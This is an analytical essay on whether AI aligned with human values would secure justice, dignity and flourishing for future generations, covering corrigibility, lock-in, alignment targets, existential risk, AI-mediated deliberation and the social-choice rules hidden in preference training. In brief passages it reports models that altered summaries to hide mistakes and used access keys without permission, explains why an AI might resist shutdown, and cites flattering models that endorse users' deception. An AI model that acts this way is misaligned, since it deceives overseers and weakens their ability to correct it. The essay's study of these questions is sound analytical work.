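# Would AI aligned with human values bring justice, dignity and flourishing to future generations?

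## What the claim says and what it takes for granted

Value alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system act on a chosen set of values. It differs from making the system capable, since a capable system can pursue almost any goal, and from making it obedient, since a person can order an obedient system to do harm. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the worry behind alignment in 1960, when he warned that people who give a purpose to a machine they cannot easily interrupt should be sure it is the purpose they really want. Many people now add the more hopeful belief that if advanced AI can act on human values, justice, dignity and flourishing for later generations will largely follow.

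The belief concerns very powerful systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Superintelligence greatly exceeds human thinking in virtually every domain. Systems like these could do most of a society's research, administration and defence, so their goals would strongly affect civilisation's trajectory, meaning its course over centuries or longer, including who holds power and which values guide it.

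### A strong claim and a modest one

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the starkest version of the strong claim in 2022. He sorted possible futures into bins and put odds on each. The top bin, "strong utopia", holds futures that realise at least 95 per cent of the value the future could have had. His odds for that bin round to 100 per cent if humanity solves every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what people would ideally want, though he called all his numbers rough and off-the-cuff. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the long-run future could go well, uses lower thresholds. It calls a future "near-best" if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and "mostly-great" if it achieves at least 50 per cent.

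Soares's certainty rests mostly on his supposition that a superintelligence reliably pursues "what people would ideally want". If that already includes fair shares, respect for persons and room for people to change their minds, such a superintelligence will deliver a superb future more or less by definition. He wants human values to go on maturing rather than be frozen as they are now, and he finds it plausible that an aligned AGI would put up some guardrails and hand many of the choices back to people. The popular claim is made with the same confidence, but it replaces what people would ideally want with "human values", or simply with what users ask for.

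The modest claim is that alignment makes a good future more likely. AI companies tend to put it this way. In 2023, OpenAI said in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not expect an "unqualified utopia". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) described a future of widespread flourishing, but added that "this outcome is not guaranteed" and then turned immediately to who will hold power.

Some people doubt even the modest claim. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, gives only a 52 per cent chance that human-controlled AGI would in expectation lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* cites this figure against the assumption that a human-controlled future would obviously be far better. The figure is a useful check on that assumption, but it covers only suffering, so someone who also values happiness, freedom or human survival could accept it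 and still hold the modest claim. Tomasik's estimate also concerns human control, which is a weaker condition than alignment with good values.

### The steps in between

Getting from alignment to a superb future takes a chain of conditions:

1. The AI does what its makers aligned it with.
2. The thing they aligned it with is good.
3. The gains reach people widely, including people not yet born.
4. People keep their standing, whether or not anyone still needs their work.
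5. People can find mistakes and correct them.

The strong claim depends on all of these conditions, so it fails if any one of them does. Even modest doubts about each add up. If the AI does what its makers aligned it to do, and each of the four remaining conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all four hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. To reach 95 per cent overall, each would need a chance of nearly 99 per cent.

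A defender of the strong claim can reply that the conditions do not vary separately. An AI acting on truly excellent values would itself ensure fair shares, treat people with respect and welcome correction, so only the choice of values would matter. That seems right for an AI with wide discretion, but much less convincing for one that faithfully serves an owner, because the owner then decides where the gains go. Correction also differs from the other conditions because it can repair a bad target or an unfair division after the fact. A civilisation that happened to get everything right at the start could do without it, but nobody could know that in advance, so a guarantee of good outcomes must include correction. The modest claim is easier to defend, because it can hold even when one condition fails, as long as alignment still improves the odds.

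The first condition is technical, and the rest of the argument assumes it is met. The laboratories have not yet met it. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, and that it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Two months earlier, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI wrote that it was still building towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. The same month, in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, ITPro described models that altered summaries to hide mistakes and used access keys without permission.

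Correcting an AI depends partly on its corrigibility, which is its disposition to accept correction, retraining or shutdown by the people responsible for it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) explains why an AI may not have this disposition. A machine with a definite objective has a reason to stay switched on, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes leaving the machine uncertain about its true objective. Suppose it estimates equal chances that a plan will bring the people it serves a benefit of 10 or a loss of 6. Acting at once yields 2 on average. If the machine waits, and the people veto the plan whenever it would hurt them, the average rises to 5, so the machine does better by letting them switch it off. This reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain. A machine already certain of the benefit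 gains nothing by waiting, so an AI fully confident that it has the right values may be the hardest to correct. Russell's proposal also assumes that people can tell a harmful plan from a helpful one.

Corrigibility does not settle who corrects the AI or whether they will want to. It may also not be enough when the AI is far more capable than the people in charge of it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

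Correction matters most where the alternative is lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. Ordinary technology does something like this on a small scale. Gabriel and Ghazavi give the example of Interstate 20 in Atlanta, which planners routed as a boundary between white and Black neighbourhoods, building a prejudice of the time into the city's layout. A later city government can move a road, though doing so is expensive. Value lock-in would be far harder to undo. All powerful actors would hold values from a narrow set, and later generations would be very unlikely to adopt any others. This could happen, for example, if an AI went on enforcing its original goals indefinitely. Lock-in need not be bad, since a permanent end to slavery would also narrow the range of likely futures. But it makes an error in the original values more harmful, and people not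 yet born would suffer most of the harm.

### Four things an AI could be aligned with

"Aligned with human values" doesn't specify what the AI follows. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, and asks how people who disagree about values could choose principles fairly. Four alignment targets cover most of these possibilities: instructions, preferences, idealised values, and principles that people choose through a fair process.

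A government might ask an AI to run a state pension in which today's workers pay for today's pensioners. With three workers to each pensioner, and a pension worth 45 per cent of the average wage, every worker must contribute 15 per cent of their pay. If the population ages until there are only 1.5 workers to each pensioner, the same pension takes 30 per cent. The loss must fall on workers, pensioners or, if the state borrows, the people who will repay the debt.

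Suppose the government orders the AI to keep the pension at 45 per cent and contributions at 15 per cent. An AI aligned with *instructions* obeys, and borrows half the cost of the system every year. An AI that followed the ministers' *intentions* might do better, if they meant the pension to last. But Gabriel points out that intentions can be misinformed or unethical, and these ministers may have intended only to get past the next election. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that people would find it difficult to instruct a superintelligence sensibly at all, whether or not it would obey.

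An AI aligned with *preferences* watches what people do. They retire as early as the rules allow and vote against higher contributions, so it lowers the pension age and the debt grows faster. But behaviour is weak evidence of what people want, because someone who retires at 60 may love leisure, be ill or have misread the rules, and the AI sees the same act in each case. Gabriel, drawing on the economist Amartya Sen, observes that people who have had few opportunities may come to want little, and an AI that went by their wants would keep giving them little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment. Future generations pose a simpler problem, because people not yet born have made no choices for an AI to observe.

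An AI aligned with *idealised values* works out what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is the best-known proposal of this kind. Citizens who understood the arithmetic would probably raise contributions early to spare their children. How far into the future their concern would reach is less clear. David Hume held that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim. On that view, a well-informed generation might care about its grandchildren but hardly at all about people born in 2200. Gabriel similarly argues that concern for future people is likely to weaken with distance if it rests on the preferences of the living. He would base it on the value those future people have themselves.

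*Principles chosen by a fair process* could lead to yet another answer. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or place in society. If they also didn't know which generation they belonged to, they would have reason to object to one generation paying 15 per cent and the next 30 for the same pension. They might instead keep the pension at a constant share of workers' take-home pay. Before the population aged, that share was 45 out of 85, or about 53 per cent. Keeping it there would raise contributions to about 26 per cent and lower the pension to about 39 per cent of the average wage, so workers and pensioners would each give something up and nobody would borrow. Other choosers might protect the poorest pensioners first, and settling such disagreements is a separate problem.

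### What engineers can settle and what they cannot

The pension AI could be perfectly reliable under any of the four targets. How to make an AI dependably act on given values is a technical question, while which values those should be is a normative one. Gabriel also distinguishes a minimalist aim from a maximalist one. The minimalist aim is to tie AI to some plausible scheme of human value and avoid unsafe outcomes, which is roughly what the modest claim needs. The maximalist aim is to align AI with the correct or best scheme across a whole society or the world, and the strong claim needs something close to that.

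Gabriel doubts the "simple thesis" that engineers could solve the technical part of alignment first and load whatever values they liked afterwards. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, has the same structure as moral theories that maximise a total, such as utilitarianism. Rights fit it less easily, because they forbid certain acts however large the total gain. The choice of method could therefore bias the choice of values before anyone has debated them.

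Some of that worry has eased since 2020, because today's language models first learn from vast amounts of human writing. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (March 2026) that such models understand human values "fairly innately", and he expects current methods to be enough to keep AI under human control. But understanding what people value does not settle which of their values to act on. The Moral Machine experiment asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare. Gabriel and Ghazavi note that respondents in poorer countries tended to give more weight to the lives of higher-status people. That view would be hard to defend even if an AI had learned it accurately.

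### Justice, dignity and flourishing

Justice, dignity and flourishing also need definitions. Codes of AI ethics use the words "fairness", "dignity" and "flourishing" so freely that Brent Mittelstadt, whom Gabriel quotes, finds them too vague to guide action.

*Justice* here means fair shares and fair treatment, both within a generation and between generations. An AI might treat every pension applicant fairly by applying the rules without bias, but the shares could still be unfair if those rules leave the cost to people who cannot yet vote. *Dignity* means a standing that does not depend on usefulness, so a person can make claims on others even when a machine does all the work that person could do. Some traditions locate that standing in relationships rather than in the individual. In the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu, for example, a person is a person through other persons.

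*Flourishing* is a life going well for the person living it, and philosophers give three main accounts of it. Hedonists hold that a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Preference theorists hold that it goes better the more a person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists hold that some goods, such as health, knowledge, friendship and autonomy, make a life better whether or not the person wants them. Gabriel considers multifaceted accounts of this last kind the most widespread, and finds that disagreement about the core elements of well-being is fairly narrow.

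The accounts still disagree about cases that advanced AI makes realistic. If people spent their days absorbed in entertainment that an AI tailored to each of them, a hedonist might find nothing missing. An objective-list theorist would ask about their friendships and what they still decided for themselves. On the preference account, the verdict would depend on what they wanted, which the AI might have helped shape. People could also flourish without justice or dignity. A country could be rich, healthy and content, with its wealth evenly divided, even though those who ran the AI could take all of this away whenever they chose.

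## How value-aligned AI could help people not yet born

An AI built this decade can benefit someone born in 2150 only through its lasting effects. An aligned system could help prevent human extinction and speed up discoveries that later generations would inherit. It might also help people today reason better about what they owe future generations, and hold governments to promises made on those generations' behalf. These possibilities support the modest claim that alignment improves future generations' prospects, though each also depends on something besides alignment.

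### Survival

Later generations can receive justice only if they exist. An AI that acts on human values would not itself wipe out humanity or push it permanently aside. It could also help protect people from other dangers, for instance by spotting an engineered virus early and designing a vaccine within days. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, gathers published estimates and finds broad agreement that the risk of human extinction in the next 100 years is between 1 and 20 per cent. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe, which also covers permanent ruin short of extinction, at about one in six.

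The number of people who would lose their chance to live depends heavily on the assumptions. For a cautious estimate, Newberry assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species. The estimate also uses 11 billion lives per century, the population that the United Nations then projected for 2100. Over 10,000 centuries, that comes to about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) lives, a thousand times as many people as have ever lived.

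The larger estimates assume a civilisation that uses more energy and lasts longer. The Sun puts out about two billion times the energy that sustains life on Earth, so a civilisation that used all of it might support 20 quintillion people. Over 2.5 billion years, that comes to roughly 10²⁷ lives. Digital minds, meaning people who run on computers, would each need far less energy, which would raise the estimates further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Newberry cites, estimates that known physics would allow 10⁵⁸ or more lives if digital minds count.

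At the other extreme, *With a Whimper* (Geruso and Spears, 2023) examines what happens if people keep having as few children as many do now. If fertility everywhere settled at the recent US level of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion more people would ever be born. About 120 billion have been born already, which would be four-fifths of everyone who ever lives.

| Scenario | Future lives | Source |
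|---|---|---|
| World fertility settles at the recent US level | under 3 × 10¹⁰ | Geruso and Spears |
| Earth only, for a million years | 10¹⁴ | Newberry |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10¹⁸ | Newberry |
| Solar System | 10²⁷ | Newberry |
| Milky Way | 10³⁶ | Newberry |
| All that known physics allows, with digital minds | 10⁵⁸ or more | Bostrom, cited by Newberry |

When scenarios differ this much in size, the largest determines nearly all of the average. Greaves and MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what people do today. They point out that even a 0.01 per cent chance of filling the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, and they take this as a reason for confidence that the expected future is vast. But the largest scenario is also the one with the least evidence behind it. The arithmetic is also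 easy to get wrong. Newberry gives a worked example for an extremely sceptical reader and reports a result of 10²⁸ lives, but multiplying the stated inputs gives only about 10²³, which is still enormous but a hundred thousand times smaller.

A bigger difficulty is the risk that remains after any one rescue. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common errors, including ignoring later risks, greatly inflate estimates of the value of reducing extinction risk. Suppose the risk of extinction is one in six in every century. Humanity would then survive only five more centuries on average. An AI that removed this century's risk but not later ones would raise the average to six. The extra century is worth around ten billion lives, which is a great deal but far less than 10¹⁴. To get an expected million years, the risk would have to fall to about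 one in 10,000 per century and stay there. So the large estimates support the value of an AI that makes the world lastingly safer much more than one that gets humanity through a single crisis.

Safety alone would not ensure a large future population either. An AI could stop every plague without changing the decline in births, which comes from how many children people choose to have. Geruso and Spears report a forecast that gives a 90 per cent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300, and find that governments have rarely, if ever, made large and lasting changes to birth rates. Such a long forecast warrants some doubt, because advanced AI could change much of what makes raising children hard. Still, even if no one leaves Earth, the total could be 30 billion lives or 100 trillion, and it is not obvious that alignment would lead to the larger number.

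How much survival is worth also depends on how good the future would be if humanity survived. In a rough calculation in *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, and that a future in which it survives would achieve 10 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 per cent of the best feasible value (20 per cent of 10 per cent), while making surviving futures as good as they could be would add 72 per cent (80 per cent of the missing 90). The inputs are guesses close to his own views, and someone who expects a decent future by default would get a much smaller gap.

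### Abundance

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote the best-known statement of the hope that AI will bring abundance, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). His main prediction is that biology and medicine would make 50 to 100 years of progress in the five to ten years after the arrival of AI that amounts to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This progress would especially benefit people not yet born, because they can inherit knowledge without using it up. For example, children today are safe from smallpox whether or not their parents were rich.

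Amodei's argument depends on what he calls the marginal returns to intelligence, or how much extra thinking helps when other things are also in short supply. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers tend to make these discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries are also made long after they become possible. Biologists knew of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Many discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once. Amodei concludes that the rate of major discoveries could rise at least tenfold.

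He does not expect a hundredfold increase, because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others. Clinical trials are also slow, though he blames much of this on drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months because the vaccines worked so well.

Events in 2026 fit this picture fairly well, including the bottlenecks. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, followed one day after the models found the proof. Mathematics needs no laboratory, so by Amodei's reasoning it should see the fastest gains.

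Elsewhere, the bottleneck has moved from producing ideas to testing them. Codreanu and colleagues, in *AI in Science* (September 2026), surveyed 637 scientists in the US and the UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 per cent said it had shrunk. These are scientists' own impressions, and a longer list of ideas may just mean more weak ones.

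In medicine, there is a further delay between having an AI system and trusting it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes a scheme that lets an AI prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample. This is a sensible way to introduce a risky technology, but it means that when patients benefit depends on how quickly the technology is checked as well as how quickly it is invented.

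Amodei is less confident that the benefits of AI will reach poor countries than that AI will make new discoveries. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and he says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI made Americans richer while doing little for Africans. Corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence than a problem in biochemistry. He is even more doubtful about peace and democracy, and sees no strong reason to think AI favours them. Because Amodei has a commercial interest in optimism about AI, these doubts are more credible than his forecasts.

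Schools offer a direct test of whether AI can deliver benefits, since a tutor that teaches well should improve the lives of the next generation quite soon. Three randomised trials reported in 2026 had different results. Google DeepMind reported in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) that eight weeks of teacher-led work with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That gain would take an average student to about the 60th percentile and is more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained the most.

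Oreopoulos and Low, in *One Click Away* (August 2026), studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used lessons from the education charity Khan Academy. Classes with an AI tutor made small gains, but so did classes that had the lessons without the tutor, and students seldom opened the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026), by Liu and colleagues, covers 30 instructors at a US university and compares sections of the same course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to take an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

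The trials differ in the pupils' age, the subject, the tutor and the measure of success, so they don't show which of these explains the different results. Plausibly, the teachers in Sierra Leone made sure students worked with the tutor, while the Tennessee students could ignore it and the university students could rely on it instead of thinking for themselves. If so, the benefit came as much from how the AI's use was organized as from the AI itself. The Sierra Leone result is also mixed for justice, because a whole class can learn more while the gap between its strongest and weakest students widens.

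### Better moral and collective reasoning

More knowledge won't help later generations much if the people using it have bad aims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that progress on philosophy's oldest questions may have been slow because the human brain is poorly suited to the work. Evolution shaped human minds for finding food, raising children and managing allies, and the ability to do philosophy may be a barely adequate by-product. On this view, people should focus on safely reaching the point where better minds exist, and leave many of the hardest questions to them.

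The idea has some force because past generations confidently defended slavery, and the present one probably has comparable blind spots. If an AI could find the flaw in an argument that everyone currently accepts, people not yet born might benefit most, since they cannot point it out themselves. But moral progress may be slow for another reason. If Hume was right that sound reasoning is compatible with any aim, more intelligence may not answer moral questions. Success in mathematics doesn't settle this, because a computer can check a proof, but nobody has a similar check for claims about what the living owe the dead or the unborn.

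AI could also help more modestly, by improving how people reason together. The kidney transplant system in the United States shows why this would be useful. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) recount how patients, doctors and advocates worked out a new rule for allocating organs after complaints that the old one was unfair. Doctors and patients praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

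The leading experiment is an earlier one from the same group at Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it in studies with 5,734 people in the UK. Each member of a small group writes down their opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings as in an election. The members then rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner in writing, and the system revises it.

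In 75 of the groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the share of a group on one side and the share on the other, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60. In the main studies this gap grew by about eight points. It did not grow in a comparison group whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. Minority views had a weight of 36 per cent in the revised statements, more than the minorities' average 29 per cent share of members.

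Another trial involved 200 people who matched the UK population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Opinion shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75 to 80 per cent, though the statistical evidence for the second shift was weaker.

These results are encouraging but have limits. The human mediators were not professionals. Groups also converged when the human's statement won, so private mediation may matter more than the machine. The system does not check facts, so if a group agrees on something false, the system will produce a well-written statement of it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from the critic Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's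 freedom to work out their own views through discussion. The 2024 paper gives a partial answer, that a group statement can set out a disagreement clearly and people may endorse it as a fair account.

Later studies put AI into live conversations, with mixed results. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member held facts that the others lacked. In 92 of the groups, an AI that did not know the right candidate summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement. Of these groups, 52 (57 per cent) agreed on the right candidate, compared with 15 of the 46 groups without the AI (33 per cent).

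Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, ran two studies in which 879 people divided real money among charities after five-minute discussions. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because these felt more inclusive, although neither surveys nor transcripts showed more equal participation. Participants also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI influenced the outcome.

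The hiring problem had a correct answer, which the group could reach by pooling what its members knew, but dividing money among charities is largely a question of values. Decisions about future generations involve both facts, such as how far the sea will rise, and values, such as how much people today should give up to limit the damage. The evidence that AI helps is better for the factual questions. Mediation also works from opinions that people submit, and the unborn cannot submit any. Tessler, Evans and colleagues note that designers could change the voting rule to give minorities more weight. Designers could also add a seat for future people, but someone else would have to write that member's opinions.

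When people reason alone with an AI, a different danger is flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering answers better and were more willing to use that model again.

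That last finding explains why the problem is hard to remove. Training a model on what users like rewards flattery. A defender of alignment can fairly answer that such a model is aligned with the wrong thing, since people who saw the effect would not want it. But then whether AI improves moral reasoning depends on what developers align it with. An AI aligned with people's expressed preferences could make a whole generation more confident in its mistakes, including mistakes about later generations.

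### Protection for those who cannot vote

Even people who reason well may act badly towards those who can't object. Greaves and MacAskill observe that, apart from climate change and nuclear waste, people in politics give almost no thought to effects centuries away. MacAskill adds that most people care far more about near-term disasters than about how well the long run goes, both out of self-interest and because of their moral views. A government that raises taxes now to protect people in 2080 loses votes at the next election and can't gain any from them.

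Public debt is the familiar example of a burden passed to later generations. If a state borrows 100, pays 3 per cent interest above inflation and keeps borrowing to cover the interest, it owes about 326 after 40 years, adjusted for inflation. Whether this harms later generations depends partly on growth. If national income grows by 2 per cent a year above inflation, the debt rises by 48 per cent relative to income. At 4 per cent growth it falls by about a third, so abundance could ease the problem. It also matters whether the money paid for something later people use, such as a railway, or for a tax cut for people alive at the time. Climate damage is harder to undo, because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries and later spending cannot reverse a species' extinction.

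Societies already try to bind themselves, with some success. In 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030, restricting the future freedom of people who were then young. Within months, parliament moved its target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The court could act because the constitution gave it the authority and because some of the people who stood to lose were already alive to bring the case.

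An AI could extend this kind of protection to people who cannot sue. Suppose a parliament adopts a rule that workers and pensioners must share the cost of an ageing population, so that none of it falls on people not yet born. An AI upholding this rule could calculate and publish what each budget would cost people born in each decade. It could notice when ministers avoided a rise in contributions by assuming unlikely growth. If the law allowed, it could refuse to approve the budget until they corrected it. Amodei imagines something similar for civil rights, where AI tools would watch for violations by courts and police, making constitutions "more self-enforcing".

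*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) explains why an AI guardian might be more faithful than a human one. Today an institution has to delegate its work to people, who also want status, money or an easy life. Designers could build an AI with fewer competing motives, test it in many simulated situations, including ones meant to tempt it, and perhaps inspect its reasoning directly. It might uphold commitments ranging from a ban on certain weapons to a rule that people must always make major decisions democratically. Such an arrangement could also last indefinitely, which brings the danger of lock-in.

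No government has yet appointed an AI to protect future generations, so the argument rests on analogy with courts, central banks and auditors. These institutions show that independent bodies can restrain a majority, but also that the majority usually keeps some means of bypassing them. People alive today would have to create the AI guardian, fund it and leave it in place when it became inconvenient. If they could switch it off, it would protect future generations only for as long as they accepted its limits. An AI they couldn't switch off would have authority over elected governments, and it would enforce bad rules as strictly as good ones.

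Germany ran into this difficulty with its debt brake, a limit on borrowing that it wrote into its constitution in 2009 partly to protect later taxpayers. In March 2025 parliament amended the constitution to exempt defence spending above 1 per cent of national income, because most members judged that Russia's war in Ukraine had made rearmament urgent. People born in 2050 will inherit the extra debt, but they may also inherit a safer country. An AI told to uphold the original limit, and given the power to do so, would have blocked the change.

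## Whose values the AI would follow

The phrase "human values" covers everything people care about, and people care about different things. In 2025, some Germans wanted to borrow for defence and others wanted to keep the debt limit, and both groups were acting on human values. Even one person's values can conflict. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so people cannot settle some conflicts between them without losing something important. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, gives the example of a system that moderates online posts. It has to balance free expression, safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy, and any way of weighting them will sacrifice something that matters in some cases.

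If Berlin is right, even a huge survey would not find the correct weights, because there are none. The system must still keep or remove each post, so someone has to supply a rule that turns many values into one decision. Alignment research often leaves this step vague. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and found that definitions of value alignment varied widely and were often shallow or missing.

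### One electorate, two winners

Suppose 100 people must decide how to pay for pensions as the population ages. Policy A keeps pensions and contributions as they are and borrows to cover the shortfall. Policy B raises contributions and trims pensions to avoid borrowing. Policy C keeps contributions as they are and halves pensions. From best to worst, 55 people rank the policies A, B, C, and the other 45 rank them B, C, A.

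A wins under majority vote because it beats each of the other policies by 55 to 45. But B wins easily under the Borda count, which gives a policy two points for each first place, one for each second and none for each third.

| Policy | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 55 | 90 | 145 |
| C | 0 | 45 | 45 |

Both results are open to objection. Majority vote gives 45 people the policy they like least, although nobody ranks B last. The Borda count overrules the 55 people who rank A first. It also makes the outcome depend on C, which all 100 people consider worse than B. If C were withdrawn, A would win by 55 to 45, even though nobody had changed their mind about A or B. Neither rule reflects how strongly people feel. If the 55 only slightly prefer A to B while the 45 dread A, then B seems the better choice, but the rankings would be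 the same if the 55 felt strongly and the 45 did not.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule of this kind has some such defect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can meet all of these conditions:

1. It works whatever rankings people have.
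2. It always produces a consistent order, never a cycle.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.
5. The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The Borda count breaks the fifth condition, as the withdrawal of C shows. Majority voting breaks the second. If one person ranks three options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

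Some political theorists conclude from Arrow's theorem that "the will of the people" is an incoherent idea. Others reject one of its conditions, or avoid the theorem by letting people grade the options instead of only ranking them. Arrow himself saw no meaningful way to compare the strength of different people's preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats results like Arrow's as warnings for AI training rather than as direct proofs about it. Some rules may still be better than others, but whoever picks the rule has to make a value judgement about which defect is most tolerable before anyone's values have been counted.

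### The voting rule inside the training

AI developers have often made that judgement without noticing. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those choices by scoring each answer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when people disagree and the reward model has no information about who made each choice, its scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule.

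*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The usual method predicts the chance that one answer beats another from the gap between their scores. The scores fit best when each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate, so an answer that wins more often on average must get a higher score. In the pension example, B wins 45 per cent of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 72.5 per cent. A averages 55 per cent and C 22.5 per cent. A model trained on these 100 people's preferences would therefore give B the highest score, although nobody chose to use a Borda count.

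The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model free to give any answer any score, so real systems will match it only roughly. Many developers also change the rule itself by first replacing each set of conflicting judgements with the majority's choice and treating the rest as noise. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win. A wins both of its contests, so it now comes first. Whether the pension AI borrows would therefore depend on a step that looks like data cleaning.

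*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives a case in which three of five people like blue best but the Borda count selects red, and treats the result as counterintuitive. A defender could reply that the Borda count finds compromises that few people strongly oppose. Critics answer that it therefore favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

A more serious problem arises when a minority has much more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose this makes 80 users better off by 1 each and 20 users worse off by 10 each. The total loss is 200 and the total gain is 80, but the training data record only that most people preferred the answer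 that left out the grant.

The rule also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences. If the 55 supporters of A pretend to rank C second, A gets 110 points, C 100 and B 90, so A wins. The other 45 can respond by pretending to rank C first. C then wins with 145 points to A's 110, even though all 100 people prefer B to C. Paid raters probably have little reason to do this today, but organised groups would have a strong reason if an AI's values determined how a country taxed or borrowed.

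The number of ways to phrase an answer can even change which answer wins. Suppose C were just a clumsy rewording of B, and everyone ranked it directly behind B. The rankings would be the same as before, so adding C would still turn A's victory into B's. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular danger for language models, which produce many near-copies of the same answer.

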